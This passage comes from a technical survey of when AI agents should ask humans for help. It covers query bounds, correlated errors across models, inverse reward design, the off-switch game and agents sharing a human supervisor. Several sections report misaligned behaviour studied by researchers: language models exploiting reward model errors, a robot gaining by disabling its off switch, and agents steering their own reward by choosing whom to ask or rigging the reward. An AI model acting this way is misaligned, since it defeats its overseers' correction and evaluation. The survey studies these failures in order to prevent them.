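3. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. An answer in one section is therefore no evidence about any other.
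4. In a section where it has never asked, the agent can only guess, and it guesses wrong half the time on average.

Suppose *L* is 1 and the agent asks 10,000 questions in a million steps, a query rate of 1%. In a world with 20,000 sections, it asks no questions in at least half of them, so it takes roughly 250,000 wrong actions. Each carries an average 1 in 80,000 risk of catastrophe, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is only around 5%, compared with 100% for the mentor.

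The number of sections has to suit the number of queries the agent can make. With a million sections, the agent would know almost nothing, but each mistake would be nearly harmless, so even if it were wrong at every step, it would have at least a 61% chance of getting through safely. With only 1,000 sections, it could ask once in each and then act safely. The proof therefore uses a number of sections between the number of queries and the number of steps.

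An agent with 20,000 queries could learn the safe action in each of 20,000 sections, but the world might instead be divided into finer sections, and the agent can't tell in advance. The theorem holds even if situations arrive uniformly at random and the agent knows the whole sequence from the start. The difficulty comes from how many different mentors are possible, since 20,000 sections alone allow 2^20,000 different policies.

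### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

Plaut and colleagues also prove a positive result for mentors whose policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the usual sense. The class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with *smooth* situations. Smoothness means no group of situations is ever more than a fixed number of times as likely as under some reference distribution. The world of independent sections doesn't qualify because its VC dimension grows with the number of sections.

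*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, by Plaut, Liévano-Karim, Zhu and Russell, presents a more general version of the algorithm. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. A default learner, built for problems without catastrophes, proposes an action.
2. The agent looks through the situations in which it has asked because of unfamiliarity, and finds the nearest one where the mentor chose the proposed action.
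3. If that situation is farther away than a threshold ε, or if there is none, the agent asks. It takes the mentor's action and stores the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at randomly chosen steps to train the default learner.

This agent asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar, not when candidate objectives disagree. Suppose the mentor has approved heating a bowl filled to 0.60 and refused one filled to 0.63, and the distance threshold is 0.05. A new bowl is filled to 0.62, and the default learner proposes heating it. The correct cut-off could still be above or below 0.62, so an agent that asks when objectives disagree would ask. This agent heats the bowl because the approved one is only 0.02 away. If that is a mistake, local generalization limits the added risk to 0.02 times *L*.

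The algorithm's default learner limits the number of mistakes, and its distance check limits the harm each mistake can do. In one dimension, over a million steps, the proof's main terms allow about 32 mistakes. If *L* is 1, each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk, for a total of about 3%. However, this estimate leaves out constants and a factor of ln *T*, which is about 14 here and could by itself raise the total above 40%.

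The distance check doesn't need a posterior or a list of surviving candidates. It works with infinitely many possible policies and with situations that never repeat exactly. The agent doesn't need to know *L* or observe any rewards, so one run satisfies the guarantee for every reward function that fits the assumptions. However, the default learner has to know the policy class, and the proposed method of approximating that class takes a lot of computation.

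### What similarity has to mean

Local generalization rules out sudden jumps in risk between nearby inputs, such as soup at 0.620 being harmless and soup at 0.621 starting a fire. Plaut and colleagues give a medical example in which a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, they argue, a better description of the two spots would place them far apart. The agent doesn't need that description, but it must be able to measure distances in it accurately. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar situations this reliably remains a major open problem.

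They also prove that a finite VC dimension and smooth situations aren't enough without local generalization. Suppose heating is disastrous only within an unknown range of fill levels, so narrow that about five bowls in a million fall inside it. An agent that asks at 1% of steps will almost certainly heat one of those bowls without asking, even though the rule is simple (ranges have a VC dimension of only 2). Local generalization protects the agent because it makes such a narrow zone nearly harmless.

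### How the number of questions grows with dimension

In the more general version, the number of queries grows like *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The table lists values of this expression, ignoring constants and the other factors in the bound.

| Dimensions | Queries in a million steps | Steps needed for a 1% query rate |
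|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10¹² |
| 3 | 180,000 | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 530,000 | 10⁴⁴ |

The agent has to collect answers throughout the space of situations, and the number of small neighbourhoods it must cover grows exponentially with the dimension. With ten dimensions and a million steps, it asks for help at more than half of the steps, and the main term in the upper bound on added catastrophe risk is still 53%. The query rate goes to zero, but far too slowly to matter in practice. The researchers suggest giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start, so it doesn't have to cover the whole space with questions.

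The 2024 algorithm needs more queries. The main term in its query count is about 100,000 in one dimension and 720,000 in ten, but its main term for added risk in one dimension is 1% instead of 3%.

These limits apply to the worst case. The agent needs fewer questions if situations stay within a small part of the space. Knowing the form of the rule can reduce the number much further. In the cut-off example, an agent that knows the rule is a cut-off can infer the right action across wide ranges of situations it has never asked about. The distance check does not use this kind of inference.

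### Mistakes that change the future

An agent with a job to do must do it while avoiding catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* therefore extends the result to environments where actions have lasting effects and nobody resets the agent. It compares separate runs by the mentor and the agent from the same starting point, so entering a trap counts against the agent.

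The proof divides the agent's shortfall into the part that comes from reaching worse situations than the mentor would have and the part that comes from taking worse actions in those situations. Local generalization must now also apply to where actions lead, so that copying what the mentor did in a nearby situation leads to similar situations with similar probabilities.

The proof treats drifting away from the mentor's likely situations as a catastrophe. Drifting can affect the reward at every later step, so the total shortfall is at most *T* + 1 times the upper bound on catastrophe risk. That bound goes to zero as *T* grows, so the average shortfall per step does too. In one dimension, the main term in the bound on total shortfall is about 32,000 out of a possible million.

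Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, considers what an agent can do without a mentor. It can abstain in unfamiliar situations and learn by acting in familiar ones. If situations come independently from one source, its average regret goes to zero. But if every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent cannot safely find out where acting is worthwhile, and no algorithm can make average regret go to zero. An algorithm that always acts on its first step can have infinite expected regret.

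### A mentor who avoids traps

Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning* also allows for the possibility of irreversible mistakes, but it doesn't rely on similarity. It assumes finitely many states and actions, and a finite list of *N* hypotheses about the environment and the mentor. The mentor must avoid ruinous actions and have more than some minimum chance of taking the best action in every state.

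At the start of each interval, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It tests each action first, and delegates to the mentor if the mentor would never take that action under some surviving hypothesis. If the evidence eliminates the hypothesis it drew, the agent takes only actions that pass the test until the interval ends, and delegates if there are none.

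With this method the agent can do better than its mentor. For example, if every action is safe, a mentor who chooses at random meets the requirements but earns a poor reward, and an agent that always delegated would do just as badly. Kosoy's agent learns from the mentor which actions are safe, and uses its own observations to find the best one. Its regret is relative to the best possible policy, not the mentor's.

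Later rewards count for less in Kosoy's model, so the time scale is an effective horizon *H*, which is 1 divided by the fraction of weight lost per step. Total regret grows like *H* to the power 3/4, and the number of delegations grows like *H* to the power 1/4. For a horizon of a million steps, the second rate gives about 32 delegations, compared with 32,000 queries for the unfamiliarity trigger in one dimension.

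The omitted factors also make a large difference here. Even if its unspecified constant is only 1, Kosoy's formula multiplies the main regret term by about 60 when there are eight hypotheses and two actions, the mentor takes the best action at least 10% of the time, and a recoverable mistake loses about one step's reward. At a horizon of a million steps, the resulting limit on regret is nearly twice the largest possible regret. It falls below 10% of that maximum only at a horizon of around 130 billion steps.

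A similar factor of about 250 raises the delegation limit from 32 to about 8,000. This is also a limit on probability, so the chance of exceeding 8,000 isn't necessarily small. These numbers describe what the proof can guarantee, but the agent may do much better.

### The guarantees side by side

The table compares these results with the schemes from earlier sections. *T* is the number of steps, *d* the VC dimension and *n* the number of dimensions of a situation. The growth rates leave out constants and logarithmic factors, except where the logarithm is the main term.

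| Scheme | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Limit on queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest algorithm | True candidate among *N*, consistent mentor | No wrong unassisted action | *N* − 1 |
| Disagreement with random situations (Hanneke) | True candidate in a set with finite *d* and θ, perfect answers | No wrong unassisted action | About θ*d* log *T* |
| Disagreement with noisy answers (Beygelzimer and colleagues) | Random situations, best candidate wrong in a share ν | Final rule nearly as accurate as the best candidate | 2θν*T* plus slower terms |
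| Abstention with inserted situations (Blanchard and colleagues) | True candidate in the set, insertions fixed in advance | About *T* to the power α mistakes | *dT* to the power 1 − α, written *d* × *T*^(1 − α), in ordinary situations |
| KnowNo | New tasks resemble calibration tasks, accurate help | At most a chosen share of tasks fail | None; it asked at 67% of steps in the kitchen test |
| Pessimistic agent | True world-model and mentor policy in the set | Probably never the first to cause a simple event | Query probability goes to zero, with no stated rate |
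| Cautious imitator | Mentor's policy in the set | Probably never takes an action the mentor never would | Finite expected sum of cubed query probabilities |
| Delegative reinforcement learning (Kosoy) | Finite hypotheses, states and actions; mentor avoids traps | Average regret against the best policy goes to zero | *H*^(1/4), with high probability at long horizons |
| Unfamiliarity trigger (Plaut and colleagues; general version) | Local generalization, learnable policy class, accurate distances | Added catastrophe risk goes to zero | *T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)) |

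## When every candidate agrees and all are wrong

The argument for asking only when candidates disagree depends on the true objective being among them. Suppose a kitchen robot has ten candidate objectives that differ over how hot the person likes their food, and none accounts for the fact that gold-rimmed plates can spark in a microwave. All ten lead the robot to microwave a gold-rimmed plate, so it does this without asking.

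When the candidate set is incomplete, the robot makes a mistake without asking for help only if all the candidates give the same wrong action. If they are all wrong but give different actions, the robot asks and the person can correct it. Agreement on a wrong action is more likely when there are few actions to choose from. For example, if the robot can only heat the plate or refuse, candidates that all choose wrongly must agree.

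In this example, nobody wrote down the rule about gold rims. Candidates can also share a mistake because they learned from the same data, such as recordings of kitchens where all the plates are plain. Or the robot may have misread an earlier answer and deleted the right objective from the set.

### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the candidates' scores alone can't reveal an error common to all of them. Their candidates are judges, models that score how good a response is. Suppose four judges give a response 7, 8, 8 and 9. The response may deserve an 8, with small individual errors that cancel out, or it may deserve a 3, with every judge overrating it by a further 5. The scores, and therefore the amount of disagreement, are the same in both cases. Telling the cases apart takes outside evidence, such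 as a person's verdict.

If each judge's error is a shared part *c* plus an independent individual part *u*, then for *J* judges:

- the variance of the average score's error is Var(*c*) + Var(*u*)/*J*;
- the expected disagreement is Var(*u*) × (*J* − 1)/*J*.

With four judges and both variances equal to 1, the first quantity is 1.25 and the second is 0.75. If the variance of the shared part rises to 4, the first becomes 4.25 and the second stays at 0.75. Adding judges reduces only the individual part. In Afrin and Shihab's tests with real reward models, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

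### Reward models with the same bad habits

A reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers to score new answers. Developers use these scores to train language models, which can learn to exploit errors in the scoring. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether combining five reward models would prevent such exploitation. They pretrained five networks from scratch with different random seeds, then trained each one five times on the same comparisons. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in their training on the comparisons.

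In one test, reward models picked the best of several sampled summaries, and a larger reward model scored each pick against a summary from the original language model. The pick scored higher 85.3% of the time when a single reward model chose, 87.3% when the choice came from an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% when the members were pretrained separately. The larger model was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models it was judging, so it may have shared some of their errors. Evaluation with a separate language model showed more exploitation.

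Even in the more diverse ensemble, the members shared some errors. About 8% of the answers in the assistant data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the language model's answers were. Summaries doubled in length. Disagreement among the reward models increased during training, so a robot using them as candidates would have asked about some of the unusual outputs, but not about the lists, which all the members scored highly. Taking the lowest score, as a maximin agent would, still gives an inflated score when all five are inflated, and it generally worked less well than other ways of combining scores.

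Using models from different developers doesn't remove the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on the average verdict of four evaluators, which were the model itself and three models from other developers. The trained model's accuracy on math problems improved at first, then fell while the average score the evaluators gave it kept rising.

### How often language models agree on a wrong answer

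In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

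Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. An agent that asked for help only when the models disagreed would have asked for help on 681 items and still got about 29 of the other 319 wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, almost none of the unanimous answers would have been wrong. The test included many items on which people disagree, so the error rate could be lower on clearer questions.

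All nine models were wrong on 51 items. On about 22 of these, they split between the two wrong answers, so the agent would have asked for help, leaving 29 on which they all gave the same wrong answer. Models that are wrong can split in more ways when a question has more possible answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families agreed on an apparently wrong answer to 6 of 198 science questions and none of 530 math problems. Two of the six turned out to be grading errors. In one of the other four, all the models made the same assumption about an accelerating wheel and calculated 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

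A designer can't rule out shared failures by comparing models two at a time. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, as if their errors were independent. All three could still be wrong together a quarter of the time, or never. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and tests it with 67 models. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 math problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The models may have given different wrong answers to some of these problems, so a disagreement trigger might have caught some of the failures.

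Confidence scores don't reliably reveal shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, GPT-4.1's confidence averaged about 0.85 and the Claude model's about 0.78, though this is based on only a dozen questions. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), which studied the triage of security alerts, found that a disagreement trigger missed shared errors more often as the models became more accurate. Better models make fewer mistakes overall, but a person who sees only the disagreements may see a smaller share of the mistakes that remain.

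### Training candidates to disagree

Ordinary ensembles tend to learn the same simple rule. If every cow in the training photos stands on grass and every camel on sand, a network can get every label right by looking only at the background. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced a method called DivDis that looks for the other rules that fit:

1. It trains one network with several output heads, each of which has to label the training photos correctly.
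2. It also runs the heads on unlabelled photos from the new setting, and penalizes them if one head's predictions help to predict another's.
3. It asks a person to label the photos on which the heads differ most, and keeps the head with the most correct answers.

The penalty pushes the heads toward statistical independence rather than opposite answers, because a head that always contradicted the background rule would still depend only on the background. One of the two heads may learn to recognize the animal. If so, the heads disagree on a photo of a cow in the desert, which triggers a question.

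In one test, every waterbird in the training photos was in front of water and every landbird was in front of land. DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background it handled worst, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble. Adding the question-asking step to the ordinary ensemble raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, because neither member had learned a good rule that could be selected using the person's answers.

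How well the method works depends on how often the misleading pattern holds in the unlabelled photos. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied this frequency. DivDis worked best when the pattern held half the time, while a similar method called D-BAT worked best when it never held. Under other conditions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points, and training more than two candidates gave no meaningful improvement. If the unlabelled data contain no gold-rimmed plates, the method can't train the candidates to disagree about them. The method in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) similarly needs training situations in which the true goal and its imitation lead to different behavior.

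A designer could instead choose existing models that are unlike each other. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how much two models' texts have in common by compressing them together. Among 38 models, the pairs that differed most by this measure had about half as much excess shared error as the most similar pairs (0.086 compared with 0.167). Excess shared error was almost the same whether the models' texts differed in meaning or not (0.139 compared with 0.141). Even the most dissimilar pairs shared more errors than chance would explain.

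### Treating the designer's objective as evidence

An omitted rule can also come from the person who writes the objective. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, give the example of a designer who rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. The designer has only dirt and grass in mind, but the robot later meets lava. Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants:

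1. The robot considers many possible true objectives.
2. For each one, it works out how well the written reward would have made it behave in the world the designer had in mind. The better the behavior by that objective's standard, the more probable the objective becomes.
3. Objectives that differ only about lava get the same support, because that world contained none. The robot therefore keeps them all.
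4. In the new world, it chooses the plan with the best worst-case reward across a sample of these objectives.

Suppose each move subtracts 1 point from the score, and the robot can take four moves across one lava square or eight moves around it. The remaining objectives give lava a value of −10, 0 or 10. The direct route then scores −14, −4 or 6, and the detour always scores −8. A robot that takes the written reward literally counts lava as 0 and drives across it, while the cautious robot takes the detour. A robot that asks for help when the objectives disagree would ask here, because the best route differs between them.

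In simulations, the cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one, even when its sensors had no category for lava and gave only 50 raw measurements. It did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into the three known types, because some lava then looked like the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would also avoid a pot of gold that the designer hadn't mentioned, and they expect follow-up questions to be an important remedy. They also warn that the method works only if the prior gives some probability to a good approximation of the true objective. If the robot saw only the red, green and blue values of the terrain and scored them by a weighted sum, probably no set of weights would represent what the designer wanted.

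A sample of objectives can also leave out important combinations. One sampled objective may penalize lava and another may penalize ice, while none penalizes both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that choosing the worst objective separately at each step made the robot more robust than choosing one for the whole route. Choosing at each step exaggerates the possible loss, since only one objective can be true, but it makes up for missing combinations.

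A robot that learns from demonstrations can discard too many candidate objectives. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a person showing a robot how to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so its distance from a laptop varies. Standard methods treat this variation as a sign that the person doesn't care about the distance, and the robot may then drop every objective that protects the laptop. Merker and colleagues' robot instead compares the variation with what it would expect if the person had been paying attention to that distance. If the variation is too large, the robot reports that it is uncertain about the laptop and requests new demonstrations. This method produced more accurate objectives than asking at random, but it works only for features already on the robot's list.

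### Checking at random when the candidates agree

The robot can also ask for help at randomly chosen steps where its candidates agree. This provides the outside evidence that Afrin and Shihab's proof shows is needed, and nobody has to guess in advance what the candidates leave out. A "none of the above" option lets a model flag an incomplete list, but it fails if the model is confident in a wrong option.

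Random checks are better at measuring a shared error than at preventing it. In Kohli's test, a person who checked one in ten of the unanimous answers would look at about 32 and find about three mistakes, leaving 26 undetected. If 300 random checks find no mistakes, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unassisted actions are wrong, as long as the situations stay similar.

If the robot checks a share *p* of its unassisted actions, it makes an average of (1 − *p*)/*p* undetected mistakes before a check catches one. That is 99 mistakes if it checks 1% of those actions, or nine if it checks 10%, however rare mistakes are. Checking at a fixed rate also means the query rate never reaches zero.

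If the robot catches a mistake and every candidate gave the wrong action, the simplest algorithm deletes them all, and the empty set proves that the true objective was not among them. A program that only updates the candidates' relative probabilities may not detect this, because the probabilities still add up to 1 however badly every candidate predicted the answer. It needs a separate test of whether its best candidate predicts well enough.

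Disagreement remains useful for deciding what to check first. In *Wrong Together* (2026), a study of language models that simulate users, 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all the models. Even so, disagreement ranked an invalid comparison above a valid one 87% of the time. But its usefulness depends on how diverse the candidates are. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing questions by disagreement among reward models worked no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving suspected this was because the reward models all started from the same pretrained network.

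### How many candidates to keep

A larger set of candidates is more likely to include the true objective, but it also causes more needless questions. Suppose each of *k* candidates independently rejects a harmless action 2% of the time, and the robot asks for help if any of them does. The robot then asks about a fraction 1 − 0.98^*k* of harmless actions. With a hundred candidates, keeping that fraction below 5% would require each candidate to reject no more than about 0.05% of harmless actions.

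The table also assumes that each candidate misses 30% of harmful actions. In the last column, 1% of harmful actions fall into a blind spot that all the candidates share.

| Candidates | Asks about a harmless action | Misses a harmful action, independent errors | Misses a harmful action, 1% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% | 31% |
| 3 | 6% | 2.7% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.24% | 1.2% |
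| 10 | 18% | 0.0006% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 87% | Almost never | 1.0% |

When candidates share a blind spot, going from five candidates to a hundred barely improves safety, but it makes the robot ask for help at almost nine in ten harmless steps instead of one in ten. Real candidates often reject the same harmless actions, so the query rate would rise more slowly. But candidates similar enough to keep the query rate down are also more likely to miss the same dangers.

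The robot can ask less often by requiring a quorum. If it asks only when at least two of the ten candidates reject an action, it asks at 1.6% of harmless steps instead of 18%. When each candidate independently has a 70% chance of recognizing a danger, the quorum adds little risk, because fewer than two recognize it only about 0.014% of the time. But if only one candidate contains the missing rule, the robot will ignore the only correct warning, so the guarantee that one true candidate is enough no longer holds.

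In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On about 14% of the questions, at least one model was right but the majority vote was wrong. A robot that asked for help at every disagreement would have avoided those mistakes, but it would have had to ask whenever even one model differed.

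A designer might therefore let one candidate trigger a question if it predicts a fire, and require a quorum for lesser harms. The original argument then still applies to fires, but the rule works only if the candidates estimate how bad an outcome would be and false alarms about fires are rare.

The other option is to drop improbable candidates. Cutting a hundred candidates to ten would lower the query rate from 87% to 18% in the example, but the result depends heavily on the designer's initial probabilities. Suppose two objectives are identical except that one forbids heating gold-rimmed plates, and the designer initially considers that one 200 times less probable. Answers about plain plates support both equally, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes. With α = 0.01 in Cohen and colleagues' rule, the objective that forbids heating gold-rimmed plates stays out of the set however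 many plain plates the person approves. Their imitator recalculates its set at every step, so a dropped candidate can return, but only after an answer that favors it over the remaining candidates. The robot would have to ask about a gold-rimmed plate to get that answer, and without the dropped candidate there is no disagreement to prompt the question.

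## The person who answers: mistakes, delay and limited attention

Most of the guarantees so far assume that a correct answer arrives whenever the agent asks. A mistaken answer does limited damage if the agent uses it for only one step, but much more if the agent keeps learning from it.

Suppose a planner like KnowNo leaves the right action out of its set in at most 15% of cases. It asks at two thirds of steps, and the person picks wrongly in 5% of those questions. For a single step:

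1. The right action is missing with a probability of at most 15%.
2. The robot asks and gets a wrong answer with a probability of 2/3 × 5%, or 3.3%.
3. The step can fail only if at least one of these happens, so the bound on failure rises to about 18%.

Over a three-step task with 85% coverage for the whole task, the human's part of the failure bound grows to 10% and the total bound to 25%. Higher coverage can't remove the human's part, because a robot that asks at every step still fails at 5% of steps.

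In the earlier example with eight dishes, suppose the person mistakenly refuses dish 1. The robot deletes every candidate except "heat anything but dish 1" and later heats the forbidden dish 8 without asking. The robot needs seven correct answers in a row, so a 5% error rate gives a 30% chance of at least one mistake. Asking each question three times and following the majority would reduce that chance to 5%, but only if the errors are independent. A person who has misunderstood the question will probably give the same wrong answer each time.

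### When to defer to a person who makes mistakes

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot should let a human overrule it. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human, *U*, may be positive or negative. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

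A rational human who knows *U* allows the action only if *U* isn't negative. Waiting therefore gives the larger of *U* and 0, which is never worse than acting at once or switching off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. The gain is again the value of information, assuming that asking has no downside.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1. The expected value is 5 if it acts at once and 9 if it waits for a rational human to decide. If the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, the expected value of waiting is 9 − 13*e*, so the robot should wait only if *e* is below about 31%. If the chance of the bad outcome is only 1%, *e* must be below about 4%.

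A confident robot therefore has less reason to defer, and a robot that is certain of *U* has no reason to defer unless the human never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because it is clear what the car should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

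The same reasoning is dangerous if the robot is overconfident. In the example above, suppose the human errs 5% of the time, and the robot puts the chance of the bad outcome at 1% when it is really 10%. The robot estimates that acting is worth 9.5 and waiting about 9.4, so it acts, even though acting is really worth 5 and waiting about 8.4.

The paper's own model of human error is more forgiving, because mistakes become rare when the stakes are high. The human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 1, the human allows an action worth −0.1 about 48% of the time, but one worth −5 only 0.7% of the time. If the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

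σ² × *s* − |μ| × P(override)

Here *s* is the average rate at which the person's chance of approving rises with *U*, and an override is a choice by the person that differs from what the robot would have done. The robot should wait if the result is positive, which requires the person's choices to track *U* closely enough to make up for mistaken overrides.

A designer could make the robot defer more by exaggerating its uncertainty, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also assume that the human is the robot's only source of information about *U*. If it had another source, the robot might do better by disabling the switch, consulting that source and then deciding for itself.

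### When the agent can choose its answer

In the off-switch game, *U* is fixed before the robot moves, and the human's choice is only evidence about it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues' *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) describes a case in which the answer determines the objective. A child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask, and will ask the mother if they want the highest score.

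Suppose asking the mother also subtracts 1 point whichever career is right. Asking her is worse under both goals, but the child still does it. The child scores each plan by the goal it will have afterwards, and 10 − 1 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father.

The proposed remedy is to make the learning process *uninfluenceable*, which means that the agent's beliefs about its reward function must have this form:

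P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | μ) P(μ | *h*), summed over possible environments μ

Here *R* is a reward function and *h* is everything the agent has done and observed. The first factor on the right links each environment to a reward function in advance, so the agent's actions can affect what it learns about the reward function but not which one is correct. The child's process meets this condition if the parents always agree, because either answer then reveals the same fact. The process doesn't meet the condition if the parents might disagree, because no fact about them settles the goal until the child picks one of them.

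A weaker condition, *unriggability*, requires only that the agent can't change the expected reward function. Armstrong and colleagues show with a chess example why this isn't enough. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays, and the agent gets a reward if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded if the opposite side wins instead. Each side is still equally likely to be the one whose victory is rewarded, so the expected reward function hasn't changed. But the agent will make the switch, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

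Defining the goal through a hypothetical, such as "whatever the mother would say if the child went straight to her", can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The researchers compared this version with the original in a small grid world where each move loses 0.1 points. When the parents were certain to give different answers, the original agent walked to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, and scored 9.5 instead of 9.9. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", it did not ask. Until it asked, it counted each goal as half right, so collecting the banker's money seemed worth 4.9.

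A fixed rule to ask whenever the candidates disagree would have prevented that refusal, but it would not stop an agent from choosing a convenient person, moment or wording. The condition is also hard to meet because someone has to define "asking" and "mother" precisely in advance. Armstrong and colleagues add that if people can modify the learning process while the agent is running, the agent can almost certainly steer that process.

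### Search, ask or work

A truthful answer may still come late, especially if one person supervises several agents. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that each have one task and lack one piece of information. In each period, an agent can search existing records or do work that doesn't depend on the missing information. It can also submit a question and continue searching or working until the answer comes. If a search succeeds first, the agent withdraws the question. The person is available in each period with probability *a* and answers at most one question at a time.

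The fact is in the records with probability *p*, and if it is there, each search finds it with probability α. After *k* failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

*q*(*k*) = *p*α(1 − α)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)^*k*)

With *p* = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. After four failures, the next search has a 4.3% chance, because the fact probably isn't there.

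Once an agent has no other work left, its best policy depends on two thresholds. The first is the number of failed searches after which it should ask. The second is the number after which it should stop searching while it waits for an answer. A search during the wait is worthwhile as long as

*q*(*k*) × (η + *w*/*a*) > *c*

where *c* is the cost of a search, η the cost of the person's time to answer, and *w* the cost of each period of delay. The expected wait is 1/*a* periods. If η and *w* are 1, *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1, the agent stops searching after five failures.

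The first threshold also depends on the cost of notifying the person. In the same example, the agent asks at once if a notification costs 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it costs 3, and after three if it costs 8. If it costs 60, the agent asks only after six failed searches, so it searches longer before asking than it would afterward.

An agent with other work to do may be right to ask sooner. In one case that Wang and colleagues calculate, an agent with no work left should search first, and the person has to answer half the time. If the agent has one unit of work left, it should ask at once and work while it waits, and the person then has to answer 75% of the time. A lower query rate isn't always a better use of the person's time, because the wait for an answer can overlap with work that the agent has to do anyway.

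### Several agents sharing one person

When several questions are waiting, the best one to answer first depends on all of them. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the person is always available. Task A is urgent, but a search will probably supply the missing fact. Task B is less urgent, but a search probably won't help. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task also needs the person, they should answer B first while A's agent searches. The search succeeds 75% of the time, and when it does, the person is free to help with the third task. Scoring each question separately can't give the right order in both cases.

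Finding the best plan exactly takes too long with many agents, so the researchers approximate it by looking at tasks in pairs. They calculate the loss for each task if it had a person to itself, then add the extra loss each pair causes by sharing one. For example, suppose two tasks both need an answer before they can progress, and the person is available half the time. The less urgent task then waits two extra periods on average. If each period of delay adds a loss of 1 for that task, the pair's extra loss is 2.

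In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this method's cost was 0.07% above that of the best possible plan on average, and 1.87% above it at worst. Its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three simple rules: asking about the most urgent task first, asking in random order, and searching once before asking. Most of that saving came from planning each task well. A version that ignored the effect of tasks sharing one person had a cost only about 1% higher with three or four tasks, but 12% higher with 48.

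The researchers also tested the method with agents running GPT-6.1 Sol, which chose suppliers for a scripted person. When the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, the method saved 11% on average over the version that ignored sharing, although the saving varied widely across the ten trials. Agents using the method asked 3.0 questions per four tasks instead of 4.0. In the model, every answer is correct and no agent acts on a guess, so these savings don't show how to balance a person's time against the risk of a mistake.

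In the model, every period of delay is also equally harmful. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that asking late can hurt real agents much more on some questions than on others. Clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10% of a task, while clarifying the inputs stayed useful until about halfway. Asking anything after the midpoint led to worse results than never asking. An agent that waits until its candidate objectives disagree about the next action can still ask in time, but only if it notices the first disagreement. If it has already acted on a wrong assumption, the answer may come too late.

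### How often deployed agents ask

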